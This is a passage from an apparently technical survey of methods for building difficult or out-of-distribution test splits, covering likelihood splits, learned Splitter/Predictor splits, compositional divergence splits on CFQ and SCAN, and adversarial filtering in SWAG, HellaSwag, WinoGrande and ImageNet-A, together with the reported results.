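They applied the method to three datasets. The task in Spider is to write a database query in SQL that answers an English question. In SNLI it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in BoolQ it is to answer yes/no questions about a passage. For SNLI and BoolQ, they split each class separately to keep the class proportions the same in training and test. For Spider, they moved items between the two sets until every basic element of the test queries also occurred in training. The accuracies below, in percent, are for splits made with the fine-tuned GPT-2. The reverse split uses improbable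 texts for training and probable ones for testing.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Likelihood split | With length controlled | Reverse split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

The likelihood split raised the number of errors by 59% on Spider, 93% on SNLI and 20% on BoolQ (33% for another model, RoBERTa-large). Length explains a good part of the effect on Spider but none of it on the other two datasets. When the split was reversed, so that models trained on the improbable texts and were tested on the probable ones, they did as well as on random splits or better. The difficulty therefore comes from testing on improbable texts, not just from a difference in probability between training and test data.

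Improbable texts are also more complex. On SNLI, the test sentences were longer, had more complicated grammar and contained more rare words. On Spider, the share of queries rated "extra hard" rose from 16% on a random split to 25% on the split made with the prompted GPT-2, although the method did not use the queries. To estimate how much this mattered, Godbole and Jia took T5-base's accuracy at each difficulty level on the random split and reweighted it to the new mix. This predicted a fall from 80.6% to about 77.2%, but the actual accuracy was 64.8%, so the change in difficulty mix accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Even on queries rated "easy", accuracy fell from 92.3% to 81.3%.

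The model used to judge unfamiliarity is usually not the one being tested. Godbole and Jia see an advantage in this method over adversarial filtering, because the performance of GPT-2, which scored the examples, dropped no more than T5's on the resulting test. Switching to a larger GPT-2 gave very similar scores but changed between 10 and 16% of the Spider test items. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) ties its tasks more closely to the tested model by using words that are rare in that model's own pretraining data. It reports that model architectures differ more sharply on rare words.

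Later experiments suggest that improbability can make a task harder even when it should be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, still fell from 92% on the most probable answers to 47% on the least probable. These experiments varied the probability of the answer, whereas likelihood splits mostly use the probability of the question.

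### Learning to find the hardest split

Clustering and likelihood are both guesses about where a model will fail. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, search for the failure directly with two networks, a Splitter and a Predictor:

1. The Splitter divides the dataset, at random to begin with.
2. A fresh Predictor trains on the training part and answers the test items.
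3. The Splitter, which receives each item together with its correct label, learns to send the kinds of items that the Predictor got right to the training part and keep the kinds it got wrong for testing.
4. The cycle repeats until the gap between training and test performance stops growing, usually within 50 rounds.

The Splitter has to learn a general rule, so it tends to treat similar items alike. Collecting the Predictor's mistakes instead would be easier, but it would miss unusual items that happened to be in the training part.

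Without further constraints, the search would find useless answers. It could leave almost nothing to train on, or put all the positive examples in training and all the negative ones in the test set. Bao and Barzilay therefore add two penalties to the quantity that the Splitter minimises:

L = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is low when the Splitter correctly predicts which test items the Predictor gets right. Ω₁ grows as the training share moves away from 75%, a figure taken from a study of tipping points in social conventions, which has no obvious bearing on these datasets. Ω₂ grows as the class proportions in either part move away from those of the whole dataset. Because Ω₁ and Ω₂ are penalties rather than fixed rules, the split can be slightly imbalanced if that makes the test harder.

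On MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a BERT model scored 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned split. Random guessing should score about 33%, so the lower score suggests the model had learned something that gave wrong answers on the test items.

In the Splitter's split of MNLI, sentence pairs with words such as "no" and "never" were mostly contradictions in the training part but mostly not in the test part. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto landscapes, the Splitter strengthened the link between land birds and land backgrounds in the training part and weakened it in the test part. In Tox21, a set of chemical compounds, it put 58% of the compounds that activate the androgen receptor in the training part, but only 17% of those that also tested active for another property, ATAD5. The Splitter was not given labels for the backgrounds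 or for ATAD5.

Bao and Barzilay then used the learned splits to improve training. They grouped the items by class and by side of the split, and trained models to do well on the group with the highest loss. On the official test sets, they measured accuracy for the worst-served subgroup that people had identified, such as water birds on land or blond men:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups from learned splits | Groups labelled by people |
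|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 64.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 41.1% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 60.4% | 72.1% | 77.7% |

This is good evidence that the search finds real subgroups, since splits that reflected only noise would hardly have helped on separate test data. However, average accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, fell from 95.8% to 87.2%.

The method can only find subgroups that occur in the dataset. If every polar bear stands in snow and every white dog on grass, no split can separate the animal from the background. The method also finds wrong labels. When Bao and Barzilay randomly changed 10 or 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled items in the test part. A low score on a learned split may therefore reflect the annotators' mistakes, and someone has to look at the items to find out.

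### A weakness, or a different rule?

*Task Discovery* shows how to make such a split without searching for mistakes. The method needs a second labelling of the same images, for example by whether they are mostly blue or mostly orange. Images on which the second labelling agrees with the human labels go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set. Both labellings then fit every training image, and a network that learns the second one gets every test image wrong by the human labels.

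The second rule should be one that networks learn readily. To measure this, *Task Discovery* trains two networks on the same labels from different random starting points and counts how often they give the same answer on new images. For CelebA and ImageNet, the second labelling was simply the output of an untrained network with random weights, which turned out to be a rule that other networks learn consistently. On the resulting splits, accuracy fell from 94% to 42% for blond hair in CelebA and from 59% to 29% on ImageNet, with no change to any image or label. (ImageNet has many classes, so there the second rule matched only a division of the classes into two groups.)

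On similar splits of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, networks with different starting points usually agreed about the test images even when their accuracy was near 50%. *Task Discovery* proves that if networks agree on, say, 90% of the test images, there is some labelling of those images on which they score at least 90% on average. These networks had therefore learned to generalise well, but to a labelling different from the intended one.

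Whether this counts as a weakness depends on which rule fits the training data better. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a case with two rules, the intended one and a shortcut. γ measures how well the intended rule matches the training labels, and ρ measures the same for the shortcut, where 1 means always and 0 means half the time. The training errors are then (1 − γ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, so the shortcut fits better exactly when ρ > γ. If noisy labels make the intended rule wrong on 10% of the training items and the shortcut is wrong on only 5%, a learner that minimises its errors should choose the shortcut.

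In the two-class splits of *Task Discovery*, both rules fit every training item, so the data doesn't favor the human one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) finds that the choice of architecture and pretraining is crucial in such cases. In its experiments with methods that learn several rules at once, switching from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. A low score on such a split shows which cues a network tends to use, but it doesn't show that the network is unable to learn the intended rule.

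In the Waterbirds training data, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, while the bird itself matches the label every time if the labels are right. Classifying by the bird therefore fits the data better than classifying by the background, but models trained in the ordinary way still misclassify more than a third of the worst subgroup, so this failure is a weakness of the learning method.

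For likelihood splits and clusters of embeddings, nobody knows what the competing rule is, or whether there is one. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that the training set may not contain everything the test requires. On SNLI, they could compare the models with people. Human accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the likelihood split, while ELECTRA-large's fell by 8.4. People can therefore work out the answers to most of the test items, although they don't have to learn the task from the training set alone.

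*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) calls a test fair only if the training data determines the answers. This can be proved for artificial logic problems. For instance, a learner must have seen "if … then" with all four combinations of true and false, and "not" with both true and false. Standard neural networks still failed on harder tests that met this condition, and those failures were clearly due to the networks. Ordinary text has no known list of parts and rules, so nobody can give the same proof for a split of hate speech or film reviews.

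With ordinary text, researchers can put some of the held-out kind of item back into training, as Reif and Schwartz did with items whose label differs from that of most items in the same cluster. Removing all of these items from training lowered accuracy on test items of the same kind by 31.8 points on average, so the missing examples caused much of the difficulty. Returning a small number raised accuracy a great deal, but the test sets remained hard, and further gains took far more examples.

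## Changing how familiar parts are combined while keeping the parts the same

A test set far from the training data usually differs from it in several ways at once. Its sentences may be longer, its words rarer and its topics new, so when a model's score drops, nobody can tell which difference caused it. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) build the training and test questions from the same basic parts, in nearly the same proportions, but make the combinations as different as possible.

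People are good at understanding new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "Who directed Inception?" and knows the verb "produce" will also understand "Who produced Inception?". Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Testing it requires a list of the parts. Ordinary text does not come with one, so Keysers and colleagues generated their questions from rules.

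### Atoms and compounds

Atoms are the basic parts of an example, and compounds are combinations of atoms. In a simplified version of the task, "directed", "Inception" and the pattern "Who [verb] [name]?" are atoms, while "Who directed [name]?" is a compound. Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Every atom occurs once in each set, so the sets differ only in how the atoms are combined. Some compounds, such as "Who [verb] Inception?", still occur in both.

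To measure how much two sets differ, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if each share is the same in both sets and 0 if the sets have no atoms or compounds in common. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. Atom divergence uses α = 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. Compound divergence uses α = 0.1, which gives more weight to whether a test compound occurred in training than to how often it occurred.

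Suppose a dataset has only two compounds, A and B, and A makes up 1% of the training set and 99% of the test set. At α = 0.5, the coefficient is 2 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.20, so the divergence is 0.80. At α = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.01^0.1 × 0.99^0.9 + 0.99^0.1 × 0.01^0.9, or about 0.64, so the divergence is 0.36. The divergence is lower at α = 0.1 because A's rarity in training counts for less as long as A appears there.

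| Share of A in training | Share of A in test | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Removing the last 1% of A from training raises the divergence at α = 0.1 from 0.36 to 0.98. The bottom two rows also show that compounds that occur only in the test set raise the divergence a lot, while those that occur only in training barely affect it.

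A long question contains many overlapping compounds, and counting them all would count some combinations several times. Each compound therefore gets a weight, which is low if the compound nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. If 90% of the questions with a certain compound also contain a particular larger compound around it, the smaller one's weight in those questions is at most 0.1. The calculation uses only the compounds with the highest total weights.

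### Splits with maximum compound divergence

The dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies. A model has to translate each one into a query for Freebase, a public database of facts. One question asks which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*. In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules used to generate the questions and queries, and the compounds are combinations of these rules within one question.

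A greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, divides the questions:

1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set, and pick the first question at random.
2. Add questions to the two sets in turn, keeping the intended ratio between their sizes. Each time, choose the question that keeps the atom and compound divergences closest to their targets.
3. Now and then remove a question, so that an unlucky early choice does not block better splits.

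A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split aims for the highest possible compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The algorithm makes random choices, so it can produce many such splits. Keysers and colleagues published three for CFQ, with compound divergences between 0.69 and 0.71. Each has about 96,000 questions for training and 12,000 for testing, and leaves out half the dataset because using fewer questions allows a higher compound divergence.

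Earlier tests for new combinations changed the combinations much less. On CFQ, training on short queries and testing on long ones gives a compound divergence of 0.18. Holding out whole query patterns, so that no pattern occurs in both training and test, gives 0.01.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch. They also applied the method to SCAN, an older dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump", which a model has to translate into a sequence of actions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the MCD splits of each dataset:

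| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The shortage of examples cannot explain these failures, because all three networks still scored above 95% on a random split of CFQ when given a tenth of the training data.

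They then made a series of splits with compound divergences from zero to the maximum. Compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²), while the ratio between the average lengths of training and test items accounted for only 11 to 22%. Length may still play some part. In the MCD splits of CFQ, the training queries were on average 16 to 27% shorter than the test queries, and the networks' incorrect outputs were about 20% too short. The split by query length was also harder than its compound divergence would suggest.

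The high R² partly reflects the wide range of divergences in the series. Accuracy can still vary a lot among splits with nearly the same divergence. The networks scored between 29 and 37% on the first MCD split of CFQ, so their average on the other two must have been only about 10%. Compound divergence predicts the general trend well, but a single MCD split is a poor basis for judging a model.

Developers also need to take care when choosing a model's settings, such as its size or learning rate, for these splits. They normally try several settings and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the training and test sets. The validation questions for an MCD split have the same unusual combinations as the test questions. Settings that do well on them will tend to suit those combinations, so information about the test set leaks into the model even though it never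 trains on a test question. Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on a random split instead. Otherwise the score measures how well developers can adapt an architecture to one known change, when the aim was to measure how well a model handles a change it wasn't tuned for.

### Data without known rules

In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) define atoms and compounds only on the answers, which in their datasets are database queries with a known syntax. They do this because questions written by people come without a record of the rules behind them. In one query language, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. To make a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split, their algorithm starts from a random split and swaps items until every atom occurs in training at least once. It then keeps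 swapping pairs of items as long as this raises compound divergence and leaves every atom in training.

This rule about atoms, which Godbole and Jia also used for their likelihood split of Spider, is much looser than the limit of 0.02 for CFQ. An atom may be common in the test set but occur only once in training, so a low score can come from rare atoms as well as new combinations. The method also does not account for how people phrase their questions, so the test set may contain unfamiliar wording. Still, it allows tests on human language, which seem necessary because Shaw and colleagues found that performance on SCAN did not correlate well with performance on questions written by people.

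In translation, the parts can be pieces of words. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (Meyer and Buys, 2023) tests translation from English into languages such as Xhosa, where a single word can correspond to an English sentence. A model that has seen "ndi-ya-qonda" (I do understand) and "u-vela phi?" (where are you from?) has seen all the pieces of "u-ya-qonda?" (do you understand?). All the models in the paper did worse on a test set with new combinations of pieces. The model that learned how to divide words while learning to translate was the most robust.

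Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, apply the method to videos of people cooking, with sound and short written descriptions. The atoms are 97 kinds of action and 300 kinds of object. The training set might show people washing celery and cutting onions, while the test set shows someone cutting celery. Atom divergence is below 0.02 and compound divergence is above 0.6. The model receives three clips with their descriptions and must predict the description of the next clip. The best system, which used features from the pre-trained model ImageBind, got 22.6% of descriptions exactly right on a random split and 9.5% on the compositional split.

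The task itself may explain part of the drop. In CFQ the correct query follows from the question, but here the model has to guess what the cook will do next. If nobody in the training videos cuts celery, a model can reasonably infer that a cook who has just washed some will do something else with it. Removing those examples changes which answer the model should expect for a given input, so the split no longer produces a pure covariate shift. A wrong guess then doesn't show that the model cannot combine "cut" with "celery". The models were also poor at predicting single atoms. When they only had to name the next object, the best model was right 45% of the time, while repeating the last object mentioned would have been right 57% of the time.

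### What makes a new combination hard

Compound divergence describes a whole split, but some items in a hard split are easy. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, fine-tuned four language models on many splits of five datasets. Depending on the dataset, all four models succeeded or all four failed on 75 to 87% of the test items. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 16 to 57%. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the item and the training data, at least for models as similar as these.

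They propose that an item is hard if its query contains a small structure that did not occur in training and resembles nothing that did. A structure here means two to four neighbouring symbols in the query, such as a function and its argument. The predicted easiness of an item is

e = min over s of ( max over t of sim(s, t) )

where s runs over the structures in the item and t over those in the training set. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If two structures differ in exactly one symbol, their similarity depends on whether the two symbols tend to have the same neighbours. In one example, "exists" and "most" occur inside all the same functions and share half their arguments, which makes them 75% similar. Any other pair of structures has a similarity of 0.

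The formula takes a minimum, so an item's least familiar structure determines its easiness. An item with ten familiar structures and one that resembles nothing in training has an easiness of 0. With the best structure size for each dataset, the formula ranked a random easy item above a random hard one 78 to 93% of the time. Ranking by length did about as well as guessing. Bogin and colleagues report that a version of their rule for whole splits predicts difficulty better than compound divergence does. This may be because compound divergence adds up small contributions from all the compounds, whereas a single unfamiliar structure can be enough to make a query wrong.

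A more recent result challenges compound divergence itself. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) made 120 versions of the SCAN training data. In every version, the verb "jump" appeared only as a one-word command, while the test set used it in longer commands. The versions differed in how many invented verbs and sentence structures they contained, but the test set was the same and the amount of training data was roughly constant. Small Transformers failed almost completely on the new "jump" commands when the training data had no invented verbs, but got up to 93% right when it had 90. Compound divergence rose with accuracy (average correlation 0.94), whereas Keysers and colleagues had found a strong negative correlation on CFQ.

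The arithmetic of the Chernoff coefficient explains how this can happen. Adding new verbs to the training data reduces each familiar combination's share of it. If a test set consists of a single compound, and that compound's share of the training set falls from 50% to 5%, the divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.26, even though the model can still learn from the compound. Meanwhile, a model trained on dozens of verbs that behave in the same way has more evidence for treating "jump" like the others.

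Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is. This criticism is fair when the measure is used to compare different training sets, but it doesn't overturn the finding on CFQ. This is because atom divergence also rose in Moisio and colleagues' experiments, while Keysers and colleagues kept it below 0.02 and compared only different splits of one dataset.

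A second experiment used COGS, where models translate sentences into logical formulas. Phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects in the training sentences but as subjects in the test. Accuracy rose from about 2% to 73% as Moisio and colleagues added other varied material to the training data, including adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, and to 92% with two artificial kinds of phrase. Adding a similar amount of text without new kinds of phrase made no difference.

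This test is unfair by the standard of Geiger and colleagues, because the training data never shows what such a phrase means as a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people understand long subjects whose structure they have never met. Their results give this some support, since the networks learned to handle the new subjects from indirect evidence. The results also mean that a low score on the original COGS test reflected the narrow training data at least as much as the type of network.

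### Ability or exposure?

Later models did much better on CFQ. The first gains came from pre-training, in which a model learns from a large collection of general text before it trains on the task. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested T5 models of several sizes. The smallest T5 averaged 21.4% on the MCD splits without pre-training and 28.0% with it. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, reached 40.9%.

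Methods designed for SCAN did not help on MCD splits. One of them, CGPS, scored 98.8% on the usual test with "jump", but only 2.0% on SCAN's MCD splits and 7.1% on CFQ's, less than ordinary networks. CGPS has a built-in way to swap one word for another, which is most of what the "jump" test requires. An MCD split is harder to pass with one such mechanism because it changes many kinds of combination at once.

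Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, collected later scores and added their own. The table shows accuracy in percent on the three MCD splits of CFQ:

| System | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 58.5 | 27.0 | 18.4 | 34.6 |
| T5-3B | 65.0 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| T5-3B with rewritten queries | 88.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
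| LeAR, a specialised architecture | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Codex with step-by-step prompts | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 |

Rewriting the queries brings them closer to the structure of the English questions. For example, a question about whether two people directed two films normally requires four clauses, one for each pairing of person and film. Furrer and colleagues combined these into one clause with a list on each side, and a program restored the full query afterwards. Their version helped only slightly, but a later one raised T5-3B's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.9%. The questions and the split hadn't changed, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the format of the answers. A low score on an MCD split is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand new combinations of words.

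The highest score in the table came from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Drozdov and colleagues used it without fine-tuning it on CFQ. They first prompted it to break each question into its grammatical parts. A program then picked 4 to 35 worked examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions to cover as many of these parts as possible. The model translated a series of simpler questions before the full one, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

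Codex is unlikely to have reached 95% simply by memorising the test answers, though it may have seen them, since CFQ was available on GitHub. Drozdov and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because simpler prompts gave worse results. That argument is not very strong, because prompts with plain examples still achieved 80.8% on a sample of 500 questions from MCD1, well above the 65.0% of T5-3B, which had trained on the full training set. A better argument is that the simpler questions in between were new, and that Drozdov and colleagues had replaced Freebase's codes with readable names, so answers recalled word for word would not have matched.

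Exposure to the combinations is much harder to rule out, because an MCD split keeps certain combinations out of CFQ's training questions but not out of the text and code used to pre-train a model. Yagcioglu and colleagues give the same warning about the pre-trained models in their own experiments. The prompts also helped the model, because people who knew the dataset had designed the steps for taking a question apart. The result shows that a large model with the right help can reliably combine familiar parts, but not that it could have learned to do so from CFQ's training questions alone. The small Transformers of Moisio and colleagues are better evidence of that kind of learning, because they were trained from scratch on data that the researchers knew in full.

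For pre-trained models, one way around the problem is to test the parts and the combination separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model fails at a task with several steps although it can solve each step. When the models could solve each step, the smallest Llama 3 model still failed at the whole task 72% of the time, and the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, failed 39% of the time. The 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion one. The gap between solving the steps and solving the whole task did not always disappear in models trained to reason at length, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test can show a failure to combine steps without any knowledge of the training data, which an MCD split requires.

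Other researchers treat the examples in the prompt as the training set. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) compares test items whose combinations occur in those examples with items whose combinations do not. On one of its measures, Mistral-large scored 83.3 on the first group and 76.5 on the second. This drop is small compared with those on CFQ, but the combinations may have occurred in pre-training, so the result only shows that the model can go beyond its prompt.

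*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) uses no splits, arguing that they test only a model's outputs. Instead, it has the model write down the rules of a task, then scores how compositional those rules are. This avoids having to decide which combinations are new, but a model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it.

Controlled training data can still expose weaknesses in pre-trained models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a small pre-trained model, on sequences of operations grouped into classes of equivalent combinations. Accuracy was high on test sequences from the classes used in fine-tuning and low when all the test sequences came from other classes.

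## Selecting test items that models get wrong

Anyone who can query a model can build a test set by keeping the questions it gets wrong, even if the model's developer keeps the training data private. By contrast, a compositional split requires a list of the parts in each example, and measuring distance from the training data requires access to that data.

A test made of items that models get wrong also leaves room for scores to rise. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that leading language models exceed 90% on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, so its scores barely separate the best models. They gathered 2,500 harder questions from experts and, according to the University of Sydney (2026), rejected any that a leading model could answer. The first scores were low but soon rose, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini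 3.

Another argument for this selection is that people who write test questions often accidentally leave clues that models can use as shortcuts. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa model on only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, and it still got 72% right, compared with about a third for guessing. Filtering out the questions that such clues give away should leave questions that require a model to compare the two sentences.

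### Swapping out the easy wrong answers

*SWAG* introduced adversarial filtering, in a version that replaces easy wrong answers instead of removing whole questions. Each of the dataset's 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and offers four endings. If a woman has just sat down at a piano, for example, she will probably put her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually comes from the video's real captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, 1,023 for each question, and a filter picked the most convincing:

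1. Give each question nine of the machine-written endings.
2. Train a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, take two endings per question that the classifier easily recognises as machine-written, and swap them for others that it rates as more realistic.
4. Repeat with a new random division until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

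The classifier combined four small networks that used little besides stylistic features, such as the length of an ending and its most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Paid workers then checked the endings. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

BERT soon scored more than 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT was mostly recognising machine-written text. It still scored 74.8% when they removed the description and left only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter had removed only the signs of machine writing that its small networks could detect.

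A stronger filter alone did not fix this. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the same kind of endings with BERT-Large, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the pool contained too few endings that it would misclassify. Accuracy fell below 30% when they used endings from GPT, a better language model.

The HellaSwag dataset used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. Filtering for convincing wrong endings also selects some that aren't wrong. On the video questions, people at first chose the intended ending only 60% of the time, so workers replaced the realistic-sounding alternatives over several rounds until the figure reached 94%. On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The test was also hard for models that had played no part in the filtering. ESIM+ELMo, for example,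 scored only 33.3%, compared with 59% on HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG.

Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, a model would need a billion GPU-hours of training to match people. In 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4. Zellers and colleagues had already proposed building a new version whenever models solved the old one, using the latest models to write and filter the endings. But the method needs machine-written endings that seem absurd to people but that models fail to rule out, and these should become rarer as language models write better.

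### AFLite

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, needs no machine-written answers. It deletes whole questions from an existing dataset, and it does not retrain a large network in every round. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a test of common sense in which a model has to work out what a word refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, "it" means the trophy. If "it" is too small, it means the suitcase. Paid writers produced 77,000 questions in pairs like this one, and other workers judged 53,000 of them valid. AFLite then thinned them out:

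1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on about 6,000 of the questions and discard these. Use the fine-tuned model to compute an embedding of every remaining question. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
2. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to predict the answer from the embedding. Record its predictions for all the other questions. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
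3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or too few remain to train on.

One of the questions that AFLite removed concerns a monkey that loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A model can answer this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loves". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 64 classifiers did not train on this question and that 45 of them got it right. Its score is 45/50, or 0.90. AFLite removes the question if that is among the 500 highest scores. Otherwise, the question stays for another round, in which the classifiers have fewer examples of the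 same pattern to learn from. If only 34 of 49 then get it right, the score drops to 0.69 and AFLite keeps the question in that round.

AFLite kept 12,282 questions. In one of them, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. The sentence has no positive or negative words for a model to match. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and guessing would score 50%. The best models of 2019 scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. The questions originally came in pairs with nearly the same words but opposite answers, to stop models from relying on word associations. But AFLite judges each question separately, so about a third of the remaining questions lost their partner.

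### Does AFLite remove shortcuts?

A linear classifier can use only fairly simple patterns in the embeddings, so a question that it answers reliably may contain a giveaway, or may just be easy. To test whether AFLite removes the right items, Le Bras and colleagues made artificial data with a known shortcut. The points formed two classes arranged in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. For 75% of the points, they added extra features that revealed the class. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about what guessing would achieve. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter had therefore removed most of the benefit of the shortcut and left the real task solvable.

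On real datasets, filtering also lowered human scores. The table gives accuracy in percent. The random subsets have as many training items as the filtered ones, which separates the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

| Dataset and test-taker | Full data | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| SNLI, people | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
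| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |

After filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell by 30 points and human accuracy fell by about 10. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy questions along with the biased ones. The filter also left some clues in the data, since a RoBERTa model that read only the second sentence of each pair still got 48.5% right.

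Training on the filtered data and testing elsewhere gives better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial similarity, for example by assuming that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. After training on all of SNLI, RoBERTa scored 88.4, 28.2 and 21.7% on the three parts of HANS. After training on a filtered third of SNLI, it scored 94.1, 46.3 and 38.5%, while a random third gave lower scores than the full dataset. The filtered data made little difference on two other collections of test sentences.

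Repeating the filtering also makes the test harder. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on SNLI after repeated filtering, but 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable items in a single pass with a single model. The choice of filter had an even larger effect, as RoBERTa scored 78.9% when the filter used embeddings from an older and weaker model. A filtered dataset can therefore lose much of its difficulty when a stronger model is released, as SWAG did with BERT.

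### Photographs that fool a ResNet-50

AFLite filters the training and test data together, so both still come from one distribution, but ImageNet-A consists of new images for testing networks already trained on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. They used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and left out those that are easy to mix up, so that every mistake would be glaring. They deleted an image if either of two versions of ResNet-50 recognised any of ten crops of it, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They also limited each confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, to 15 images.

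The dragonfly images in ImageNet-A came from a pool of 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and 80 clear ones were then picked by hand. Hundreds more could have been picked with more time, but such images are still rare, so a score on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a network fails on ordinary photographs of dragonflies.

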